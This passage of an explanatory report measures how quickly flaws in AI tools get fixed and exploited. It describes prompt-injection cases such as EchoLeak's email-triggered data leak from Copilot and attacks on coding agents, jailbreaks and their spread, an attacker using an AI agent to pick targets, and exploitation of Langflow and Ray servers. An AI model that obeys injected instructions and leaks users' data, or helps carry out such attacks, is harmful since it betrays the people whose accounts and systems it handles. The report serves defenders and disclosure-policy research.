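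Fixes in ordinary code can be incomplete in the same way. The developers of PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, fixed a vulnerability by adding a check at two places where the program loads tools, but they missed a third. The remaining flaw later received its own entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, as a bypass of the first patch. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which describes the case, distinguishes between blocking the reported trigger and restoring the security rule that the trigger broke. For the bank, the rule would be that nothing written in a letter can make the assistant reveal account details.

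Four of the 41 MCP server repairs (10%) left the flaw exploitable. A study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes in ordinary software did not fully remove the vulnerability. With only 41 repairs, the true rate for MCP servers could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 23%, so these figures don't show that fixes for AI tools fail more often.

A good retest first runs the original attack on the old version. If the attack fails there, the test is faulty, and a failure on the new version proves nothing. The tester should then run the original attack many times on the new version, followed by variants with new wordings, file types and routes into the system. Someone who hasn't seen the filter should write the variants, and the engineers shouldn't see all of them, or they may tune the filter to the test. The tester should check what the system did, such as whether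 it sent account details outside the bank, and not just whether its answer sounded safe. The tester should also include harmless requests, and repeat the whole set whenever the model changes.

Even if the original attack fails hundreds of times, the tester learns almost nothing about other wordings. If she also tries 50 randomly chosen variants and none works, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of variants of that kind work. An attacker who tries a hundred might still find a few that work, and the tester may not have thought of every kind of variant.

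### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The MCP study gives the clearest start and end points for measuring how long security vulnerabilities in AI tools take to fix. Shi and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers from a public database and popular GitHub projects up to February 2026. Developers fixed 41, an average of 37.3 days after the first public report. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended. Developers had responded to nine of these without mitigating them and had ignored the other three.

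The 37.3-day figure is a mean, which a few very slow repairs can raise, so the median may be lower. But the count starts at the first public report, so it excludes any time maintainers spent on a private report beforehand. Leaving out the unfixed flaws also lowers the figure. Even if developers had fixed all 12 on the study's last day, the average for all 53 would have been about 50 days.

The other main source is Cobalt's testing of its customers' products. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) analyzed these tests and found that customers had resolved only 21% of serious findings in AI products. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) put the figure at 38%, still the lowest of any type of test. The later report covers more than 16,500 tests of all kinds at nearly 3,000 organizations. According to Cobalt, the median time to resolve the AI findings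 rose from 19 days to 36.

| Source | What it measured | Typical time | Share unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | First public report to repair, MCP servers | 37 days (mean) | 23% |
| Cyentia Institute and Cobalt, 2025 | Time to resolve serious findings in customers' AI products | 19 days | 79% |
| Cyentia Institute and Cobalt, 2026 | The same, one year later | 36 days (median) | 62% |
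| *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* | Release of a fixed library to its adoption by language model projects | 11 days (median) | Not part of this measure |

The typical times in the table leave out unfixed flaws. Cobalt's customers are also businesses that pay for testing, and they probably take security more seriously than most.

Cobalt's customers resolved 69% of serious findings across all kinds of software in 2024, taking a median of 37 days. For AI products, the median was similar, at 36 days, but customers resolved only 38% of those findings. In Cobalt's data, AI products therefore differ from other software mainly in the share of flaws that get fixed, since completed fixes take about the same time.

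Fix times for ordinary software vary widely between programs. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix each flaw it reports to them. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that, among fixed cases, the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. For the Chrome browser, the median for outside reports was 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. When a report named an AI system as the finder, Chrome's developers fixed the bug in 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been clearer or the bugs easier to fix, so the gap doesn't prove that using AI tools speeds up fixes.

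For many people, the flaws that matter most are in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of their developers appears to publish comparable figures, with a start date, an end date and a count of reports still open. A few large customers may be able to ask for these figures, but everyone else has to rely on individual cases.

### The bias from unfixed reports

Suppose a company receives reports of ten flaws on the same day. It fixes six of them, on days 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80, and the other four are still open on day 90. The median time to fix those six is 35 days, and the company could truthfully publish that figure. But by day 35 it has fixed only three of the ten flaws, and it doesn't reach half until day 60.

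If the company then fixes the last four on days 100, 120, 140 and 160, the median among fixed cases doubles to 70 days. A customer who looks only at that median would think the company had become slower, although it had only completed the remaining fixes. The time until half of all reports had a fix is still 60 days.

Something similar may have happened in Cobalt's data. In 2025, customers had fixed 21% of serious AI findings. If the median fix took 19 days, about 10% of all these findings were fixed by day 19. The same calculation for 2026 gives about 19% by day 36. The share nearly doubled in nearly twice the time, as one would expect if teams worked at the same pace but for longer. Cobalt's explanation is that teams had previously fixed only the easiest flaws and are now tackling harder ones.

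It is hard to be sure, because Cobalt's 2025 *State of LLM Application Security Report* calls the 19 days a mean. A mean can't be used in this calculation, and comparing it with a median could exaggerate or hide a change. Cobalt also has an interest in presenting a rising number to customers as progress.

Cyentia recommends measuring the half-life of findings instead, which is the time until half of them are fixed. For serious findings of all kinds, it is 10 days at the best organizations and 249 days at the slowest tenth. In the 2026 data for AI products, customers as a group had not fixed half of their serious findings, so their half-life can't be calculated yet. That result is more informative to customers than the 36-day figure.

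In practice, reports arrive on different days, and one from last week has had little time to get a fix. Dropping it would waste information, but counting it as a failure would be unfair. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates, each time a fix occurs, the share of reports still open that day that were fixed. In the ten-report example, suppose that two of the four open reports were only 25 days old at the last count. They count as open until day 25 and then drop out of the calculation. The method estimates that 60% of reports get a fix by day 60, compared with 50% if the company had watched all ten for the full 90 days. Its main assumption is that newer reports are no harder to fix than older ones, which may be false if a new product introduces a new type of flaw.

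### Cases with public dates

| Case | Report | First remedy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | April 2025, though accounts differ | More problems in May; fix and publication by 11 June |
| AI coding agents, tested by Johann Rehberger | Before publication in August 2025 | Within days at some vendors | Some vendors unresponsive |
| PraisonAI | 2026 | Check added in two places | Third place turned out to be open |
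| Audit of 414 MCP servers | 68 flaws filed by August 2026 | No public date for most | 19 public, 49 under a 90-day embargo |
| Claude Fable 5 | By 12 June 2026 | Access withdrawn that night | Access restored about the start of July |

The EchoLeak flaw let an outsider extract private data from Microsoft's office assistant by sending the user an email, without the user clicking on anything. Aim Security, the startup that found it, contacted Microsoft in January 2025. According to Aim, Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, called the five months very long for a flaw like this. He said it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw to them because it was so new.

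The Decoder says that Microsoft rolled out a first fix in April, while TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* says that a fix was ready then but that Microsoft delayed it. The first mitigation took about three months if users received it in April, and probably closer to five if they didn't. Microsoft said that it had updated its products and that no customers had been affected, but it doesn't seem to have published a timeline.

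By this report's definition, the flaw may not have been fully fixed even in June. Gruss said the long-term remedy is to redesign agents so that they keep trusted instructions separate from untrusted data. Microsoft had blocked the known route and was adding more layers of protection, which is sensible when nobody knows how to remove the cause. Aim sells protection for AI agents, so it has a reason to stress that the problem goes beyond one product.

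Rehberger, a security researcher, published a report on a different flaw every day in August 2025 on his site, Embrace The Red. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025) lists ten products or groups of products he had covered by the middle of the month, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules, all vulnerable to prompt injection. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), every coding agent he reviewed had flaws, which he reported to the vendors. Many vendors fixed theirs quickly, some within days. One aim of the series, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), was to draw attention to unresponsive vendors. Because the same researcher reported the same kind of flaw to each vendor, much of the variation in fix times probably comes from how vendors handled the reports. But their products also differ, and a flaw that one vendor can fix by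 changing a permission may require a redesign at another.

The Fable 5 case is unusual because the first remedy was to withdraw the whole model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the US government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Willison's access ended at 9:59 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company spent about two weeks reviewing the report with the government and partners including Amazon, and that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected few people, but Anthropic has an interest in making that claim. The case gives no time-to-fix, because the date of the original report isn't public and the model's return doesn't show that anyone fixed a flaw.

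No similarly detailed timeline seems to exist for a jailbreak reported to several developers. The closest precedent is an older case, recounted by Piao and colleagues, in which Boucher and colleagues told several commercial providers of language systems that invisible changes to a text could mislead their models. The researchers received little response, and most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time. If only one provider had fixed it and publicized the date, readers would have seen one encouraging case without learning that the other providers had left the flaw unfixed.

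Coordinated disclosure makes this problem worse, because finders usually wait for a fix before they publish. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a study of 312 vulnerabilities in Java software in which 86% had a fix before disclosure. In the MCP audit (*Exposed by Design*, 2026), 49 of the 68 reported flaws were still secret, so a count of published flaws would have missed nearly three quarters of them. Rehberger's series may be biased the other way, since a researcher who wants vendors to respond has a reason to publicize the slow ones. Lent and colleagues suggest that academics may often publish flaws without telling the developer, and those flaws have no report date.

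### Do rewards or deadlines change the time to a fix?

No public data compare how long companies take to fix AI flaws under different rewards or deadlines. Some comparisons exist for ordinary software, but each has a serious weakness.

Vendors took a median of about 100 to 120 days to fix flaws under the Zero Day Initiative's 120-day deadline, and an average of 52 days in 2021 under Project Zero's 90-day deadline. The difference is consistent with shorter deadlines speeding up fixes, but the two programs report different flaws to a different mix of vendors, and a median is not directly comparable to an average.

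Lbath and colleagues also compared the share of reports that code owners had fixed. It was 58% to 94% for programs that sent carefully selected reports to outside maintainers, and 5% to 26% for programs that sent reports in bulk. XBOW, the AI testing tool, sent reports in bulk through HackerOne's bounty platform, and 130 of its 1,060 reports had been fixed by June 2025. A bounty therefore doesn't guarantee a quick fix. However, Lbath and colleagues warn that the programs' reports differ in severity, validity and age, so the gap between selected and bulk reports can't be attributed to how they were sent.

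A company's own deadlines are weak evidence too. In the survey for the 2026 Cyentia report, 57% of executives said their organization consistently met its targets for fixing flaws, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. Organizations that test continuously were 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as those that test occasionally or to satisfy auditors, though they probably also have more engineers and money.

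A larger reward may not speed up a fix, because the money goes to the finder, not the engineers. It could speed up fixes if it encourages clearer reports, as OpenAI says of its bonus for quality, or slow them down if it brings in more reports than the engineers can handle. A platform could test this by offering the bonus on a random half of its programs and recording all five clocks for every report, including those that never lead to a fix.

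Deadlines would be easier to test. A platform could randomly give some reports a 60-day deadline and others 90 days. It would need about 340 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 65% in the share fixed by day 60. One company would need more than two years to collect that many at the rate Google received generative AI reports in its program's first year. A platform that handles reports for many companies could probably finish much sooner.

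## Exploitation before and after a flaw becomes public

Whether a fix comes in time depends on when attackers learn of the flaw, if they ever do, as well as on how long the fix takes. Even a two-day fix comes too late if attackers learned of the flaw a month earlier. They may use a flaw while it is still secret, after it is published but before a fix exists, or after the fix comes out, against people who haven't installed it. Bounties, deadlines and embargoes affect these three kinds of attack differently.

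### What each rule can prevent

| Kind of exploitation | Bounty | Deadline | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication (zero-day) | Can bring the report forward | Can speed up the fix | Doesn't stop attackers who already know |
| After publication, before a fix | Little direct effect | Can cause it if the company misses the date | Prevents it if the secret holds until the fix |
| After the fix, against users who haven't installed it | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Helps only if details stay secret after the fix |

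Zero-day exploitation often begins before the developer receives a report, so a bounty is the measure most likely to help at that point. An embargo can make these attacks worse, because users who would have switched the product off don't know about the flaw.

The second kind is the one that disclosure rules control most directly. If nobody publishes until a fix is ready, it can't happen.

Once a fix is out, the rules have little further effect, and the risk depends mainly on how fast people update and how much attackers can learn from the announcement. This third period barely exists for a model on a company's own servers. But a lot of AI software runs on customers' own machines, including tools for building agents and for spreading training across many computers. The best-documented attacks on AI software are against programs like these.

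### Attacks on Langflow

Langflow is a free program that lets people build AI agents by connecting boxes on a screen. Its users often store keys for AI services, cloud accounts and databases in it, so a Langflow server is worth breaking into. A detailed advisory published on GitHub on 17 March 2026 described a vulnerability, CVE-2026-33017, that let anyone run code on a Langflow server without logging in.

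The security company Sysdig set up decoy servers within hours of the advisory. According to its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the first attempt came 20 hours after the advisory, from an automated scan that checked whether the servers were vulnerable. Other attackers soon went further, and after about 25 hours one began copying out secrets. Nobody had posted working attack code on GitHub by then, so Sysdig concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory's text.

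The attempts came from six internet addresses. Four of them sent the same test, and the other two shared a server, so there may have been as few as two attackers. The decoys show how quickly attackers arrived, but not how many businesses they broke into. Sysdig put the decoys online only after the advisory came out, so they also can't show whether anybody used the flaw before 17 March.

Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, reported on 26 March that Langflow's release notes and two public databases listed version 1.8.2 as fixed, but the attack still worked on it. A pre-release build blocked the attack. The real fix, version 1.9.0, came out on 14 April, according to the security vendor Penligent. Attackers therefore had 28 days between the flaw's publication and the official fix, and for part of that time, users who had updated to 1.8.2 thought they were safe.

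CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and sets deadlines for federal agencies to deal with them. The deadline for this flaw was 8 April, six days before the official fix. To comply, an agency had to run the pre-release build, restrict access to the server, or switch Langflow off.

An embargo until 14 April would have kept the advisory's details from attackers for those four weeks. The flaw might not have stayed secret, though, because anyone who studied the maintainers' fix for an earlier Langflow flaw could have noticed it. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reported that Aviral Srivastava found it that way. Attackers had already used the earlier flaw by May 2025, when CISA warned about it, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within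 hours, CISA warns*.

More Langflow flaws followed.

| Flaw | Publication or fix | First known attack | CISA listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-34291 | Described in a December 2025 report | By May 2026 | May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Published 17 March 2026, fixed 14 April | 18 March | 25 March |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Fixed in version 1.9.2 | 25 June | 7 July |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Fixed in July 2026 | By 5 August | 5 August |

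The Hacker News (2026) reported the first of these listings. In the two rows with an observed first attack, the CISA listing came a week or two after attacks began, so a listing date can only give the latest date by which attacks had begun. Attacks on the flaw in the last row might therefore have started before the July fix, or only afterwards, against people who hadn't updated. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) gave no details of how attackers were using that flaw. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected, so there were plenty of old copies to attack.

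In June, Sysdig saw clear evidence of the third kind of exploitation. One attacker used CVE-2026-55255 and the March flaw against the same server in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026). The attacker focused mostly on the March flaw even though a fix for it had been available for ten weeks, presumably because enough people still hadn't installed the fix.

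Some attackers also use AI tools. The Hacker News describes an attacker in China who had a DeepSeek model choose targets and carry out some of the attacks. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded, against more than 460 targets. When an attempt to use the March Langflow flaw failed because of the target's restrictive settings, the AI agent searched for other flaws. Restrictive settings can therefore protect a server that has no fix, but an automated attacker can quickly try other flaws.

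The attacks continued into the autumn. Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks on another Langflow flaw on 1 September. Three days later, eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that the catalog now included a flaw in LiteLLM, which passes requests to different companies' models. In October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit yet another Langflow flaw. Attackers seem to return to a popular program once they know how it works, so Langflow's record probably overstates the risk for less popular AI tools.

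### A Ray flaw that its developer disputed

Ray is a free program that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across many machines. In late 2023, outside researchers reported five flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth let anyone who could reach a Ray server over the network run jobs on it without logging in. Anyscale called this "a long-standing design decision", in a statement quoted by TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers*. Users were supposed to keep Ray on a closed network, and Anyscale said it intended to offer a login feature later.

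Many users didn't keep Ray on a closed network. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported attacks that it named ShadowRay. In *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, the company says it found hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines. Attackers had taken passwords and database credentials and were using the expensive processors to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo also found keys for OpenAI accounts on the machines and reported them through OpenAI's bounty program, so a bounty can help limit the damage even after a break-in.

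The first mining software that Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024. Oligo also found that an internet address involved had accepted connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, before the researchers' disclosure, so the attacks may have started as zero-day exploitation. But an open port is weak evidence of a break-in, and MITRE's *ShadowRay*, which also dates the campaign to September 2023, seems to rely on Oligo's findings.

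With no fix, every attack after publication was of the second kind. A deadline couldn't help because Anyscale had already decided that there was nothing to fix, and neither could an embargo, because it has to end eventually. The dispute also weakened the usual benefit of publication. Public databases marked the flaw as disputed or left it out, and many scanning tools skip disputed flaws, so security teams that relied on those tools got no warning.

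Anyscale's position has some merit, since a program built to run other people's code has to trust whoever sends it. But its advice didn't reach enough users. When a second campaign began in 2025, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand during the first, according to BeyondMachines. That figure includes all exposed servers, whether or not they were compromised. One wave of attacks ended on 5 November 2025 and another began on 17 November. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, January 2026) reported that several separate groups were using the flaw more than two years after it became public. Requiring a login by default would probably have prevented most of these attacks.

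### Does finding flaws earlier reduce attacks?

A bounty is supposed to reduce attacks by getting flaws reported to the developer first. Some evidence from ordinary software supports this. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (2012), Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey used two years of security alerts to study flaws that finders had sold through brokers. Attacks on these flaws were less common and spread more slowly than attacks on flaws that became public in other ways. However, brokers choose which flaws to buy and usually work with the vendor before publishing, so the payment itself may not explain the difference.

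*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines what happens when companies suddenly get much better at finding flaws in their own products. It compares 13 organizations that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, with others that had no access. Twelve of the 13, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic itself, got access through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. IBM joined in May. Nearly all the flaws involved were in ordinary software.

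Mosk used public records of 176,384 vulnerabilities from January 2024 to October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in a Chinese database. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. A second group of 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, is more similar to the Glasswing firms. Some firms in that group may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the program on 2 June, so Mosk ended that comparison in May. Each estimate is the change at the Glasswing firms minus the change at the comparison firms over the same period.

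| Outcome at the Glasswing firms | Before access | Estimated change | Comparison firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per firm per month | 29 | Up about 120% | Chinese |
| Flaws disclosed per firm per month, to May 2026 | 29 | Up about 40% | Large non-Chinese |
| Share exploited within one month | 1.4% | Down 0.9 points | Chinese |
| Share exploited within three months | 1.9% | Down 1.2 points | Large non-Chinese |
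| Number exploited within three months, all firms | About 6.5 a month | No significant change | Large non-Chinese |

The extra disclosures included high-impact flaws, which rose about two and a half times, and flaws that no automatic test can confirm. They don't seem to have come from a backlog of old reports, because the median time between reserving a catalog number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. As a check, Mosk also repeated the analysis with a false start date one year earlier and found no effect, as expected if the program caused the increase.

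Some of the rise may be due to other AI tools. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and when Mosk allowed for a separate change from that month, the increase linked to Mythos fell from about 120% to about 63%. The 63% figure is probably too low, because several firms were already using Mythos in March and this method attributes March's increase to Opus 4.6.

#### Fixes and outside researchers

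Vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk measured this with 658 flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users.

These figures cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still secret, but the study's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Engineers may therefore have a long queue of secret flaws to fix. If attackers get models as good as Mythos before the firms clear that queue, they could find many of the same unfixed flaws.

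Outside researchers had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than expected, based on a comparison with researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' code, and they were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

Flaws credited to outsiders at the Glasswing firms roughly tripled despite the 57% decline, mostly because of people who had no credited finds in 2024. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about four to 32 per firm per month. For the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their 2024 work on these firms' code, the decline comes to only about one fewer flaw per person every two years. Some of it may have been under way already, since these researchers' output at the Glasswing firms had been falling gradually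 during 2025.

#### A smaller share of a larger total

The fall in the exploited share may reflect a rise in disclosures rather than a fall in attacks, because the share is the number of exploited flaws divided by the number disclosed. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 342 flaws a month, and attackers used about 6.5 of them, or 1.9%, within three months. If disclosures rise by two thirds to 570 a month and attackers still use 6.5, the share drops to 1.1%, although the firms' customers face as many exploited flaws as before.

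Mosk reaches the same conclusion and attributes the lower share to dilution. When an AI model finds a flaw by reading code, usually nobody is exploiting it yet, whereas companies often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack. Adding many AI-found flaws to the total therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

The unchanged number of attacks is still fairly good news, because the firms published many more flaws, which could have helped attackers. Public attack code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but there is no sign that attackers used the additional flaws. Attackers may have limited time and choose only the most rewarding flaws.

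The data can't show whether earlier discovery prevented any attacks. If it did, the number of zero-days should fall, probably after a delay, because by the launch attackers had already developed most of the ones they used in mid-2026. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year. The study estimates a fall of about 34% in flaws exploited within three months, but a standard 95% interval runs from a fall of 68% to a rise of 38%. For flaws exploited within one month, the interval includes a doubling.

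#### Limits of the Chinese comparison

Chinese firms are useful for comparison because none of them could have had access to Mythos, but they differ from the Glasswing firms in important ways. Five vendors account for about two thirds of the flaws in their products, and the top two, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. Chinese law requires firms to report such flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers from publishing details before a fix is available. Mosk found no sign that these rules or their enforcement changed around the launch, though public data doesn't include flaws that never reached a public database.

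The comparison is weakest for attacks. The first public evidence that attackers have used a flaw in a Chinese product typically appears 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with by the day of publication for the Glasswing firms. A one-month window therefore misses most attacks on Chinese products. In the main study period, attackers were known to have used eight Chinese flaws within three months of publication, compared with 59 from the Glasswing firms. The 0.9-point fall in the exploited share depends on this small group, and Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established.

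Chinese firms have good AI models of their own, so the study measures the advantage of Mythos over other AI tools, not the effect of using AI at all. Anthropic chose the participants, who are mostly huge companies with strong security teams. A small developer with the same model might find as many flaws but take much longer to fix them.

### Why time-to-exploit figures can mislead

Security companies often say that attackers now need only hours to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. Sysdig cites figures from the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 vulnerabilities, showing that the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. The Langflow attacks in March are consistent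 with these reports.

But these figures leave out the vast majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. Mosk's data include both exploited and unexploited flaws. The table covers ordinary software flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 and tracked until 28 October 2026.

| Affected firms | Flaws | Known to be exploited | Median days from publication to first evidence, exploited flaws only |
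|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing | 9,246 | 2.4% | 0 |
| 26 large non-Chinese | 5,287 | 1.4% | 6 |
| Chinese | 3,906 | 1.6% | 175 |
| All others | 84,790 | 1.5% | 17 |

The median of zero days in the top row covers only the 221 flaws known to have been exploited, not the other 9,025. A security manager who expected attackers to use each new Microsoft flaw on the day it became public would be wrong about 98% of the time. Some attacks go unnoticed, so the true share of exploited flaws is somewhat higher, but it would have to be more than 20 times higher for most flaws to have been exploited.

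The trend can also mislead because slow attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet. Suppose that of every ten exploited flaws, attackers use four within a week of publication and six only after two years, and that this never changes. A researcher looking at flaws from 2018 at the end of 2024 will see all ten, with a median of two years. For flaws from 2024, the researcher will see only the four quick cases, with a median of under a week. Attackers will seem a hundred times faster, though they haven't changed. Mosk avoids this problem by giving every flaw the same window of one, two or three months. It is unclear how much of the Zero Day Clock's decline this explains, though attackers have probably become faster too.

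Studies also define exploitation differently. Some count the appearance of working attack code, which researchers often publish as a demonstration, and others count attacks on real systems. In Mosk's data, about 4.6% of the Glasswing firms' flaws had public attack code, nearly twice the share with known attacks. Attack dates are also uncertain because they record when somebody noticed an attack, not when it began.

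The fast figures are most useful for flaws like the March one in Langflow, which required no login, took little effort to exploit, and affected a popular program that holds many valuable keys. Sysdig puts the median time for organizations to install patches at about 20 days, which is far too slow for a flaw like that but probably acceptable for most others. A study that Mosk cites found that zero-days remained unpatched for a median of nine days and a mean of 34 after somebody detected an attack, so most vendors respond fairly quickly but a few take months.

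### Jailbreaks

Outsiders know much less about jailbreaks because they can see only part of what happens. Sysdig could rent servers, install Langflow and wait for attackers, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with ChatGPT, since misuse happens in private conversations on the company's computers. There is also no public catalog of jailbreaks that people have used to cause harm.

Outsiders can see when somebody posts a jailbreak and how often others copy it. Lent and colleagues point out that putting an academic paper on an open website is also public disclosure. If the researchers release their code too, this is much like publishing attack code for a software flaw. But a popular post may lead to very little harm, because most people who try a new jailbreak probably want to see whether it works, and some of what they get the chatbot to do, such as swearing, is harmless.

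The same three kinds of exploitation exist for AI systems, with some differences. Suppose that in the month before someone posts a jailbreak, three accounts are already using it to get help with cyberattacks. In the week after the post, 5,000 accounts try it, and 20 of them want help with cyberattacks. The company then adds a filter, and five of the 20 find a new wording that still works. A bounty might have led to an earlier report and stopped the first three. An embargo would have kept the method from the 20, unless they found it themselves. Neither would do much against the last five, because stopping them requires a broader fix. These five are the counterpart of attackers who target users who haven't installed a software update.

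Only the developer could produce numbers like these for a real case. When a jailbreak appeared online, the developer could search past conversations for earlier uses, count the accounts that tried it each day, and distinguish curious users from dangerous ones. It would miss conversations it hadn't kept and versions of the jailbreak too different to recognize. Developers publish reports on misuse they have caught, but these can't show how much went undetected.

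Outsiders can more easily study how long a posted jailbreak keeps working. A researcher could collect 200 public jailbreaks and run each one 20 times a week on the same models until it stopped working. She would need permission to test, and she would have to record model changes, because a jailbreak may fail after an unrelated upgrade. She could then compare how long jailbreaks lasted when their finders had warned the developer before posting them and when they had not. There is little such public data, so claims that a posted jailbreak lasts only a few days, or that it spreads to criminals within hours, are mostly guesses.
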